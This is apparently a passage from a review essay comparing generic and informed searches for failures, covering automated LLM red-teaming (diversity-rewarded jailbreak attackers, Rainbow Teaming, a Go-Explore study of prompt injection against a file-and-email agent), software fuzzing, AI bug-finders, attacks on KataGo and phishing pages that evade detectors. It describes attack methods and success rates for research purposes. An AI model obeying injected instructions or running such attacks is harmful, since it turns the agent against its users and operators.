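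The entropy bonus, which makes the attacker's choice of words more random, added a little variety when tested alone, but far less than the full method. An attacker can pick at random among a few known test cases without discovering new ones, whereas the novelty reward depends on a record of what the attacker has already tried.

Variety can also help an attacker find its first success, because mode collapse can leave it repeating prompts that don't work. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, an attacker without a reward for variety wrote prompts consisting almost entirely of the words "would" and "you" and never drew a toxic reply. With the reward, 31% of replies were toxic.

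*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao et al., 2024) separates the choice of goal from the choice of attack. A language model first generates thousands of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then makes a series of attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts as input, and gets a higher reward for a successful attack in a new style. To measure style, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each attack's embedding that relates to the goal, so that a change of topic doesn't count as a new style. They also penalise long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise increase its measured variety by adding arbitrary text.

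They compared their method with others on jailbreaks of GPT-4 Turbo. Higher variety scores mean that the attacks differed more.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
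| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The untrained attacker produced the most varied attacks, but almost none succeeded, so variety is worth little by itself. The curiosity reward's success rate varied widely across three training runs, and Beutel and colleagues thought its attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their higher variety score. Their own method leads in style variety partly because they trained it on that measure.

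The generated goals also had less influence than the table suggests. A general moderation tool counted any unsafe reply as a success, so the attackers mostly learned to elicit whatever it would flag. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the replies met the assigned goals, the success rate was 15% for single attempts and 3% for the versions with several attempts.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) organises its search for prompts in a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells whose prompts are weak, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell's risk and style. If a judge model finds the reply to the new prompt more unsafe than the reply to the cell's current prompt, the new prompt replaces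 the current one.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts worked on two small Llama models and 98% on two other models. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch did worse. A prompt that works for one kind of harm therefore seems to be a useful starting point for another.

The search fills the grid automatically, but people choose its axes from their own knowledge. Samvelyan and colleagues expanded an existing list of risks, chose styles such as role play and misspellings, and wrote examples of each style by hand. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used the same method with 10 risks and 12 styles, for a total of 120 cells.

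This choice affects any claim about coverage. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) defines coverage as the share of cells that contain a prompt. If a team filled a 100-cell grid and then added two styles with ten cells each, its coverage would fall from 100% to 83% although its attacks hadn't changed. A grid of general harms has no cell for forbidden refunds, so a team could fill it completely without testing the shop's refund rule.

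Variety can also be measured without fixed axes. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups prompts by how compatible their texts are. However, this could separate two versions of one strategy just because their wording differs. PIPETTE's dictionary partly avoids this problem by grouping explanations of attacks. The dictionary grows as the attacker discovers more strategies, but it contains only those the attacker has found, and people wrote the language model's instructions for what to treat as a strategy.

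### Generic and targeted prompts in the Go-Explore study

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) compared generic and targeted searches on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. The agent could use files, email, the web and a command line, and some of its files contained malicious instructions. The search method, Go-Explore, was taken from research on video games. It keeps an archive of situations it has reached and returns to the less-visited ones to explore further.

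The targeted search used human-written prompts to lead the agent towards particular dangerous actions, such as deleting a file. In 90 seconds, it produced 13 alerts and the generic search produced two. Bhatt and colleagues counted an alert as a verified attack only if the agent read malicious instructions, immediately took a dangerous action, and completed it. By this standard, the targeted search found one attack and the generic search found none.

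The targeted version found one attack and the generic version found none, which is almost no evidence that targeting helps. If the two versions were equally good, a single attack would come from the targeted one half the time. The targeted version also made 70 tool calls while the generic version made four, so it may have found the attack because it was more active. In another experiment, which gave each version 60 seconds, the generic search found two verified attacks and the targeted search found none.

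The results also depend heavily on the *random seed*, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of the search with five seeds each. One version treated two situations as the same if the agent had used the same tools, and the other also compared the details of the conversation. The table shows the number of alerts.

| Version | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Average |
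|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Tools and conversation | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The second version looks more than twice as good on average, but without seed 42 both versions average 1.75. The comparison of generic and targeted prompts used only seed 42. Between 70% and 90% of the study's alerts were false positives, so even a large difference in alerts may mean little. Bhatt and colleagues suggest averaging over three or four seeds, but they base this on one sequence of five seeds and acknowledge that others should check it in their own setting. The study is stronger evidence that single runs are unreliable than that either kind of search is better.

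It also shows a limit to repeating the same search. With no filter protecting the agent, 20 searches with different seeds found four types of attack. Increasing the number to 100 searches brought the total of verified attacks to 54 but found no new types. A different method might have found a fifth type, or the agent might have been vulnerable to no others that the detector could recognise.

### Harms named in the instructions

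Red-team instructions can narrow a search before it begins. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a general request to make the AI behave badly to a single named risk with listed subcategories. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same class of harm under instructions that have almost nothing in common.

In the simulations, changing the named area of harm typically shifted the odds of success by an estimated factor of 1.24, while changing the target model shifted them by 1.31. Those factors would raise the average success rate of about 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The estimates are rough because the main experiment covered only three areas of harm and five target models, but they suggest that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

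Naming a narrower harm in the instructions can also leave the attacker with fewer ideas that work. For harms to people's autonomy, the attack success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest instructions to 15.3% with the most specific. On one older Mistral model, it fell from 23.8% to 9.7%.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". Their experiment partly supports this conclusion, showing that instructions affect how often an attacker succeeds, but they didn't count the distinct harms found under each set of instructions. It is reasonable to expect a team to overlook harms that nobody named, but measuring this would require a list of the harms found under each set.

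### Failures that the oracle recognises

Even a varied search with broad instructions finds only what its oracle classifies as a failure. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* argues that most automated red-teaming skips the hardest part by starting with a classifier that already recognises the failure. If such a classifier is reliable and efficient, the developer could simply use it to filter the model's training data or replies. Hong and colleagues argue that testing is still useful because a filter may force the model to generate several replies before one passes, which takes more computation, and sometimes none will pass.

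An experiment in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* shows how much the oracle matters. To make text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, produce false statements, the researchers used the same kind of trained attacker with two classifiers. They trained one classifier on an existing dataset of true and false claims, and the other on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which people had labelled.

With the first classifier, the attacker learned to produce toxic nonsense that the classifier reliably marked as false, which exploited a weakness in the classifier rather than in GPT-3. With the second classifier, the attacker wrote prompts about American politics that drew replies on topics that are often the subject of misinformation.

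The second classifier had an extra label, "neither", which the researchers added after noticing that many of GPT-3's statements, such as opinions and vague claims, were neither clearly true nor clearly false. The label covered 18% of the statements and made the classifier harder to fool with text that made no factual claim. The researchers would have had little reason to add it if they had started with a ready-made definition of failure.

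Rewarding variety can make a faulty classifier's results more misleading, because each new way of triggering a false positive counts as a new success. Hong and colleagues used their curiosity method on Llama 2 7B, which had produced no toxic replies in its developer's tests, and found 196 prompts that drew replies their classifier labeled toxic. One of the four examples they published is a reply saying that becoming a doctor isn't realistic for a language model, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic. The reply is confused, but most people wouldn't call it toxic, so the 196 prompts probably include an unknown number of false positives.

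A carefully built oracle also excludes some failures. Human labellers judged GPT-3's statements by common knowledge, and the two labels for each statement agreed only 60.5% of the time. Labellers were supposed to mark obscure claims as "neither", even if a specialist would know the claim was false. An attacker trained on these labels therefore gets little reward for eliciting a subtle medical or legal error, however often the model makes one.

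## Software fuzzing: experiments and field record

Fuzzing offers some of the clearest evidence of what random and informed searches each find. Searches for false statements or harmful replies need a person or a model to judge the results, but software testers can often rely on crashes, which are plain failures. Testers have also run generic searches for more than 35 years, on programs whose faults they can trace to particular lines of code.

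### Random characters

Fuzzing began by accident when a researcher connected to a work computer by phone during a storm, and noise on the line added stray characters that crashed several standard programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested this deliberately by feeding up to 100,000 random characters at a time to 88 utilities, such as text editors and compilers, on several versions of the Unix operating system. Depending on the version, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or stopped responding.

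Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, repeated the experiment three decades later. Random input still made 9 of 74 utilities fail on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). The rate had been 9% on Linux in 1995 and 7% on macOS in 2006. The increase doesn't prove that the software got worse, because the new inputs contained up to 100 million characters and nine utilities failed only on inputs longer than the old maximum.

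Other failures took only one character to trigger. Bison, a tool for building compilers, hung on a file containing a single carriage return. Look, which searches a file for lines that begin with a given word, hung if the file's first character was a null byte, and had probably done so since 2004. Someone who knows what these programs are for would probably test them on typical files. Random testing doesn't have this bias, which helps explain how it found mistakes that had survived for years.

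### The coverage-guided loop

The original fuzzer learned nothing from an input except whether the program had failed. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input runs. They follow a loop that Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, describe in general form:

1. The tester supplies one or more starting files, called seeds, which form a queue.
2. The fuzzer picks a file from the queue.
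3. It makes a random change, such as flipping a few bits.
4. It runs the program on the changed file and records which branches of the code the program took.
5. If the program did something new, such as taking a branch for the first time, the fuzzer adds the changed file to the queue.
6. The fuzzer returns to step 2 until it reaches its goal or runs out of time.

The fifth step makes the search far more efficient than blind guessing, because the fuzzer builds on any file that gets slightly further into the program. It can then reach deep code through a series of small, lucky changes.

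### Getting past a parser

The loop stalls when no small step counts as progress. This often happens in the parser, the part of a program that checks the format of its input and rejects anything malformed. In 1995, Miller's group sent random data to programs that used the X Window graphics system. Most of the data got no further than the code that processed incoming messages. Miller and colleagues recall that the researchers then made the messages increasingly valid by giving every field a permitted value, keeping mouse clicks inside a window and matching each key press with a release. More valid messages reached deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs.

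Such knowledge can make a large difference. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte marker. A random guess has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of matching it, the same odds as for the 32-bit number in Böhme and Paul's example. At 1,000 tries per second, a fuzzer guessing at random would need 50 days on average to get past the check. If the file also needed a second four-byte marker and the program didn't indicate when the first was right, the average would be about 585 million years.

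Coverage feedback helps if the program checks the four bytes one at a time. A file with the right first byte then reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and can work on the second byte. Suppose the file has 1,000 bytes and each try sets one randomly chosen byte to a random value. The chance of getting the next byte right is 1/1,000 × 1/256, or one in 256,000, and the fuzzer has to succeed four times, once for each byte.

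A *dictionary* is a list of words or codes that the tester expects the program to recognise. If the dictionary has 50 entries, including the marker, and the fuzzer writes a random entry at a random position, the chance of success is one in 50,000.

| What the fuzzer has | Average tries | Time at 1,000 tries per second |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the four bytes | 4.3 billion | 50 days |
| Feedback after each correct byte | 1,024,000 | 17 minutes |
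| A dictionary of 50 entries | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| A seed that already contains the marker | None | None |

The generic feedback provides most of the improvement here. But many programs compare all four bytes in one operation, so a file with three correct bytes takes the same branch as a file with none. In those programs, the feedback doesn't help find the bytes, but the dictionary works just as well.

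Klees and colleagues review several generic ways around this problem. Steelix and Angora add code to the program that reports to the fuzzer how close it came to satisfying a condition. T-Fuzz removes checks that keep the fuzzer from reaching new code. Driller uses a *symbolic executor*, which treats the input as a set of unknowns and works out which values would lead the program down a chosen path. These methods automatically get information from the program that a person would otherwise have to supply in a dictionary.

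### Where people add knowledge

Other fuzzers let people add knowledge to one part of the search while chance continues to drive the rest:

- **Csmith** changes the search space and the oracle. It generates random but valid C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong, even if nothing crashed.
- **Nautilus** changes the proposals. The tester supplies a grammar for the input language, and the fuzzer replaces whole units, such as an expression, instead of single characters.
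- **Zest** also changes the proposals. It starts from a generator of valid inputs written by a developer, and mutates the random choices that the generator makes instead of the finished file.
- **FuzzFactory** changes the objective. Testers can reward inputs for something other than new branches, such as using more memory.
- **IJON** changes the objective too. Someone who has read the code marks values that show progress, such as a player's position in a maze, and the fuzzer keeps inputs that produce new ones.

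Putting more knowledge or reasoning into each test doesn't always find more bugs. Klees and colleagues cite a comparison in which the fuzzer AFL found 68 bugs in a set of programs within 24 hours, while the symbolic executor angr found 16. AFL tries far more inputs than angr, which analyzes each path carefully. This fits Böhme and Paul's argument that a systematic method can do worse than random testing if each of its tests takes too long.

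The choice of seed can also affect results more than the choice between two methods. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in the program nm when it started from an empty file. When it started from a small file with some content, it found 24, and AFL found 23. These counts don't show how many bugs each seed helped to find, but a researcher who tried only one seed could have misjudged the value of AFLFast's improvements.

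### Crashes that only one method found

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) is one of the few studies of any kind of search to report overlap. The researchers ran the original random method and AFL++, a successor to AFL, on ten Linux utilities and ten new versions written by AI agents, and traced each failure to a specific line of code.

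| Type of failure | Found only by random input | Found only by AFL++ | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Hang | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Three of the seven crashes in the first column were in `less`, a text viewer for which the study gives no AFL++ results. Excluding those three, random input found four crashes and AFL++ found ten, still with none in common. AFL++ was the stronger method overall, but a team that replaced random input with AFL++ would have missed four crashes.

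The search spaces may explain part of this. The random tests varied a program's options and its input data together. AFL++ varied the data with no options set in one test, and the options with fixed data in the other. A crash that needs both an unusual option and unusual data would have been very hard for AFL++ to reach in either test. Chance may explain some of the rest, since a second run of either method could have found different crashes.

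The study also provides some evidence about informed search. Before anyone fuzzed the programs, the AI agents that had written them, which ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, audited the code. They looked for suspicious operations, worked out the conditions needed to reach each one, and wrote inputs to trigger it. In dash, a program that runs typed commands, they found that a syntax error in input containing a null byte caused an infinite loop. In less, a program that displays text files, their tests revealed more than 200 uses of memory that the program had never set to a value.

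The agents repaired the bugs they found, sometimes over many rounds. Fuzzing then exposed two crashes and three hangs in the finished programs. A generic search therefore found failures that an informed one had missed. The comparison is only partial, because the agents were testing code they had written and might have overlooked the same problems both times. Nobody fuzzed the programs before the repairs, so it is also unclear how many of the repaired bugs fuzzing would have found.

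### Counting bugs

Even with an oracle as simple as a crash, researchers have often drawn unreliable conclusions. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers and found problems in every evaluation. Nearly three fifths of the papers appeared to compare single runs. On nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs the ranking reversed, with medians of 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. In another test on nm, AFL was ahead after six hours and behind after 24. *SoK* (2024), a later review of fuzzing evaluations, also stresses how sensitive results are to the target, the environment and chance.

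Most of the papers counted crashing inputs and used a rule of thumb to remove duplicates. AFL's rule treats two crashes as different if their inputs cover the code in different ways. To check this rule, Klees and colleagues applied every later repair to cxxfilt, a small program that decodes names in compiled code, and grouped the crashes by the repair that stopped them. Nine repairs stopped all 57,142 crashes that AFL had counted as unique.

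Another common rule groups crashes by the functions that were running when the program crashed. This produced far fewer duplicates but sometimes merged different bugs. In five cases, a fuzzer found a bug through only one crashing input, and this rule would have discarded that input as a duplicate of another bug.

Many researchers measure coverage instead of counting bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, tested this substitute with ten fuzzers on 24 programs, running each combination 20 times for 23 hours each. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs. As a fuzzer covered more of a program during a run, it found more bugs, with an average correlation of 0.91.

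But the fuzzer with the highest coverage doesn't necessarily find the most bugs. When Böhme and colleagues ranked the ten fuzzers by coverage and then by bugs, the rankings had a correlation of only about 0.5. For pairs of fuzzers that differed clearly on both measures, the better fuzzer usually depended on the measure for 10% to 20% of programs. These comparisons between fuzzers are what matter when choosing one, since the earlier result mostly reflects that coverage and bug totals both grow with time.

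Coverage may nevertheless be a better guide than these figures suggest. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the programs into random halves and found that the ranking of fuzzers by bugs found on one half agreed only weakly with the same ranking on the other. Bugs are so rare that luck has a large effect on the ranking. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bugs did. On Magma, a benchmark designed for comparing fuzzers by the bugs they find, coverage and bugs predicted it about equally well.

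### The cost of the next bug

Generic search works well at a very large scale. By 2020, Google had fuzzed software continuously for several years on more than 25,000 machines and found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects. Böhme and Falk (2020) report these figures in *Fuzzing*, which investigates what a tester gains by adding more machines.

Researchers ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But in a fixed time, each doubling of the machines adds only about the same number of extra bugs. In a test on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, this rule explained at least 97% of the variation in the average results. If each doubling adds one bug, finding ten more bugs takes about 1,000 times as many machines.

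Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines by dividing the discovery times from ordinary runs by the number of machines, rather than running them all. This assumes that machines share their work perfectly, and real machines would do somewhat worse. The vulnerability tests went no further than the equivalent of 256 machines, so it is uncertain whether the rule holds for increases far beyond that.

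The pattern makes sense if failure regions vary enormously in size. Suppose one in 1,000 random inputs triggers a program's first bug, one in 10,000 triggers its second, and each later bug is ten times rarer than the one before. A million tries will almost certainly find the first three bugs and have a 63% chance of finding the fourth. Ten million tries will almost certainly find the fourth and have a 63% chance of finding the fifth, so each tenfold increase in tries adds about one bug.

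Prior knowledge therefore becomes more useful as a search continues, which is another reason to save it for the rare bugs that quick generic testing misses. For one of those bugs, a prior that makes each test 1,000 times more likely to hit the failure region helps as much as running 1,000 times as many machines.

### Running a faulty line without triggering the fault

A fuzzer can run a faulty line of code many times without finding the fault. For example, checknr, a utility that checks whether the opening and closing commands in a document match, has a line that adds each opening command it reads to a list with room for 100 entries. If 101 commands are open at once, the line writes past the end of the list. Checking an ordinary document runs the line repeatedly without harm, and a coverage report would mark it as tested. The mistake dated from 1994, and Miller and colleagues exposed it with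 4.8 million random characters.

A test must run a faulty line of code to expose the bug, but Böhme and colleagues explain that this is not sufficient, because many bugs appear only when earlier steps have put the program into a particular state. They cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half of the bugs appeared in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. The tests found these new faults mostly in code they had already run.

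Coverage feedback can help fuzzers somewhat in finding bugs like the one in checknr. AFL keeps an input if it runs a known branch much more often than before, so it might gradually build up more open commands. This wouldn't help with a fault that depends on an unusual relationship between two values, since branch counts don't reflect that relationship.

Many harmless runs are also weaker evidence than they seem. If one run in a billion triggers a fault, five million independent runs have only a 0.5% chance of finding it. A fuzzer's runs aren't independent, because it makes most inputs by changing earlier ones, and those inputs may all leave the program in similar states.

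A weak oracle can cause the same problem. In the AI-written version of `less`, the agents wrote code that accepted 11 command-line options but never used them. The fault went undetected through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Shafique and colleagues found that some of the agents' tests checked only whether the program accepted an option, not whether the option had any effect. Fuzzing couldn't have found this fault because an unused option doesn't cause a crash.

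### AI bug-finders in heavily fuzzed code

AI models can now look for such faults by reading the code, and they have found some that years of fuzzing missed. In an early case, Big Sleep, a Google AI agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine (Google Project Zero, 2024). The developers fixed it on the day they received the report. Google's researchers then tried traditional fuzzing and failed to find the same flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

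The project relied partly on the prior that a fixed bug shows what kind of mistake to look for elsewhere. A passage quoted by Willison (2024) explains that attackers kept exploiting variants of bugs that developers had already fixed, and that fuzzing wasn't catching them. A language model can read both the fix and the remaining code, but a coverage-guided fuzzer can't use this information unless someone turns it into seeds or a new objective.

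In another passage that Hasnain quotes from the announcement, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the Big Sleep team says a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective at finding vulnerabilities. The case is therefore better evidence for using knowledge of the target than for choosing language models over fuzzers.

Google has also combined the two. A fuzzer can test a function only if someone has written a *fuzz target*, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to that function. Google (2024) had language models write these programs, which led, among other discoveries, to a vulnerability in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The fuzzer searched the code that the model had chosen to test. Without a suitable fuzz target, a larger fuzzing budget would not have helped, because the fuzzer would never have reached the vulnerable code.

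Much stronger models followed in 2026. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it.

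By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. It found them with several Claude models, and people reviewed them before it reported them. Anthropic knew of fixes for 629, or about 12%.

The discoveries show that an informed search can find faults that generic searches have missed at the budgets people actually use, but not how many faults the informed search misses. Developers of heavily fuzzed software have already repaired the bugs that fuzzers find easily, so any new method tested on that software is tested only on the bugs that remain. A fairer test would give a model and a fuzzer equal budgets on software that neither had tested before, and list the bugs that each found. Fuzzing found five failures in programs that AI agents had already audited, which suggests that each method would find bugs the other missed.

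### What carries over to AI models

The clearest lesson for red teams is to count causes instead of attacks. If 57,142 crashes can come from nine bugs, thousands of successful jailbreaks may also exploit only a few weaknesses. Software testers can often confirm a cause by fixing one piece of code and checking which crashes stop. This test is less reliable for language models because retraining usually changes many behaviours at once, so 1,000 jailbreaks that stop working afterwards could still have had different causes.

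Running code does not always trigger its faults, and trying an attack strategy on an AI system does not always expose the failures it can cause. A red team may try role play against a chatbot 1,000 times and mark that strategy as covered, although a particular role in the middle of a long conversation would still work. Branch coverage is harder to apply to language models, because a typical model performs much the same sequence of calculations on every message and so has few branches to count. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage.

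Each new discovery probably takes more tests than the last in AI models as well, since this requires only that some failures are far rarer than others. Bhatt and colleagues' Go-Explore study fits this pattern, because five times as many searches found more attacks but no new types. However, the difference in speed between generic and informed search is much smaller for chatbots than for software. A fuzzer can often run 1,000 tests in a second, while a model that reads code takes far longer over a single idea. Even a random message to a chatbot requires a full reply, so an informed message may take only a few times as long. A prior therefore doesn't have to improve the odds of finding a failure by nearly as much to be worth using.

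Software fuzzing differs most from red-teaming a chatbot in its oracle, the check that decides whether an input succeeded. Rerunning an input that crashed a program will usually crash it again, but a chatbot may not repeat a harmful answer, and two careful judges may disagree about whether it was harmful. A generic search against a chatbot can therefore collect thousands of false successes before anyone notices, which rarely happens when success means a crash.

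Even in software, a crash is a clear oracle for only some failures. Miller and colleagues counted a program as successful if it ended normally, whether or not its output was correct. Hangs also required judgement. In the later study, the researchers estimated that one utility would need 155 hours to finish processing a huge file, and they counted this as a hang. To find wrong answers, testers need something to compare them with, which is why tests with Csmith use several compilers. A red team can make a similar comparison when there is a clear rule, as with the shop's refunds, but many harmful answers have no such reference.

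## Case reports from deployed and expert-level systems

The rules of Go decide who has won, which gives testers as clear an oracle as a program crash. Professionals and enthusiasts have used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019. These players had a good chance of finding KataGo's weaknesses if knowledge of the task was enough, but a program with a generic goal found a serious one first. Phishing and commercial chatbots provide contrary cases, in which people succeeded with simple tricks and no gradients.

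### A weakness that Go players had missed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program with the sole aim of beating KataGo:

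1. The attacker starts with random weights, so at first it plays terribly.
2. It plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because it should exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.
3. Before each move, it runs KataGo's network to predict the replies.
4. When it wins often enough, the researchers switch to a later version of KataGo, and eventually to one that searches more.

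The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

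They repeated the training against the repaired version and got a different attack. The new attacker leads KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually rates its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also works on KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
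|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. This may explain why experts hadn't found the weakness. A strong player normally tries good moves, so an expert is unlikely to try the odd-looking play that leads to the ring. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in the three years since KataGo's release. They also tried several simple handwritten attacks. One won almost half its games as White against the original KataGo, but none worked well once KataGo had the passing rule.

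People learned the ring attack quickly once they had examples. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional the win. Other players used the attack to beat several other leading programs.

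Without further training, the attacking program itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it still modeled its opponents' replies on KataGo's. A generic search had found the weakness, but a person could understand the general idea and adapt it to a new opponent.

### Knowledge behind the Go attack

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker a generic goal but a great deal of help. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position, although it had no access to the weights or gradients. KataGo's developers had published versions from throughout its training, which served as gradually harder opponents. The attacker also used KataGo's network design, including features built by hand for Go.

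Human judgement also helped to direct the search. One member of the team had constructed a board position that exposed a problem in KataGo, and this inspired the project. The passing rule then blocked the easy attack, so the next search had to find a different one. Neither step gave the attacker any information about rings, so the case is still good evidence that a generic objective can reveal a failure that experts have overlooked. It is weaker evidence about what an outsider could achieve without a copy of the target.

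### Defences that left other attacks open

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions based on the ring attack. The original attacker lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions and tried two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the problem.

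| Defence | New attack | Search by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from chosen positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Same version | Gift of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| Practice from chosen positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
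| Same program | Ring, from a separate attacker | 512 visits | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The defences made some attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports a 27% win rate for the first attack in the table when KataGo uses 65,536 visits. The separate attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when its opponent used 4,096 visits. But training a new attacker usually took far less computation than training the program it beat. The gift attack took 6% as much, and the separate attacker took under 5%.

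Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. After nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. It still lost to new versions of the ring attack, although people see little difference between these versions and can defend against all of them about equally well. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular examples, whereas a human who understands the idea can apply it to a ring of any size.

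The attackers had a similar problem. Every attacker in the nine rounds used some kind of ring, so the defended program saw little variety. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early copy that hadn't yet learned to use rings. It discovered the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recovering. Another attacker started from the same copy and trained against the program that had been through the nine rounds. It learned a ring attack. Generic search can therefore find a surprising weakness and then keep returning to it, much as the attackers with mode collapse did.

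The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates don't show how vulnerable later versions are.

### Phishing pages that passed a working detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) investigated whether criminals use the gradient attacks that dominate research. They found no incident involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate companies' websites to steal passwords or payment details.

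In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most looked unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 of the others, tried to work out how each had confused the detector, and found no evidence that the attackers had used gradients. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reports that 25 pages had a restyled company name, 20 had cropped images, 13 had no visual logo, 11 had a stretched logo, eight had background patterns and three were partly masked.

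These changes make sense to someone who understands the task. A detector that looks for familiar logos may miss an altered one, while a hurried customer still recognises the company. The criminal has to get past the detector and deceive the customer, so the customer is part of the oracle. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Some pages deceived almost everyone, while others were so badly made that most people noticed.

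However, the researchers inferred the criminals' strategies from the finished pages, without asking them what they had intended. A cropped logo could be a deliberate trick or the result of careless copying. The same method might also miss a gradient attack that made very small changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without leaving proof.

The way the company collected the pages could also hide successful gradient attacks. Draganovic and colleagues describe how such a detector scores pages by their similarity to known brands. It blocks pages with high scores, treats pages with low scores as harmless, and sends the rest to human analysts. A very effective attack would lower a page's score enough to avoid the analysts. The sample of 100 therefore probably contains partial successes, while the best attacks of either kind would be missing.

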